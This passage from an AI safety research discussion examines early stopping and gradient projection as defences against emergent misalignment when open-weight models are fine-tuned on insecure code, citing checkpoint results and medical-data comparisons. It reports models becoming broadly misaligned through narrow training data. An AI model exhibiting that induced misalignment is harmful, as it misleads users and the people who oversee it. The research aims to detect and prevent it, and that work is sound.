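Stopping training early can also help without projection. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and saved copies during training. In each of the seven runs that led to emergent misalignment, they looked for the last copy that was not significantly less aligned than the same model trained on secure code. Those copies had already learned 93% of the coding task on average (range 75% to 100%). In one DeepSeek model, the last such copy came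 after 8 of 40 steps.

The test for a safe copy may have missed small amounts of misalignment. A short run with gradient projection still needs to be compared with an equally short run without it, because the short training might account for the whole benefit. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the two kinds of learning were harder to separate with medical data, where early stopping avoided the unwanted side effect in 67% of cases.

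Early stopping works in these cases because the model learns the intended task, or already knows it, before the unwanted dependence has fully developed. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, the network learns the shortcut almost from the first step and the core rule more slowly. Stopping early there would leave a network that had learned only the shortcut.
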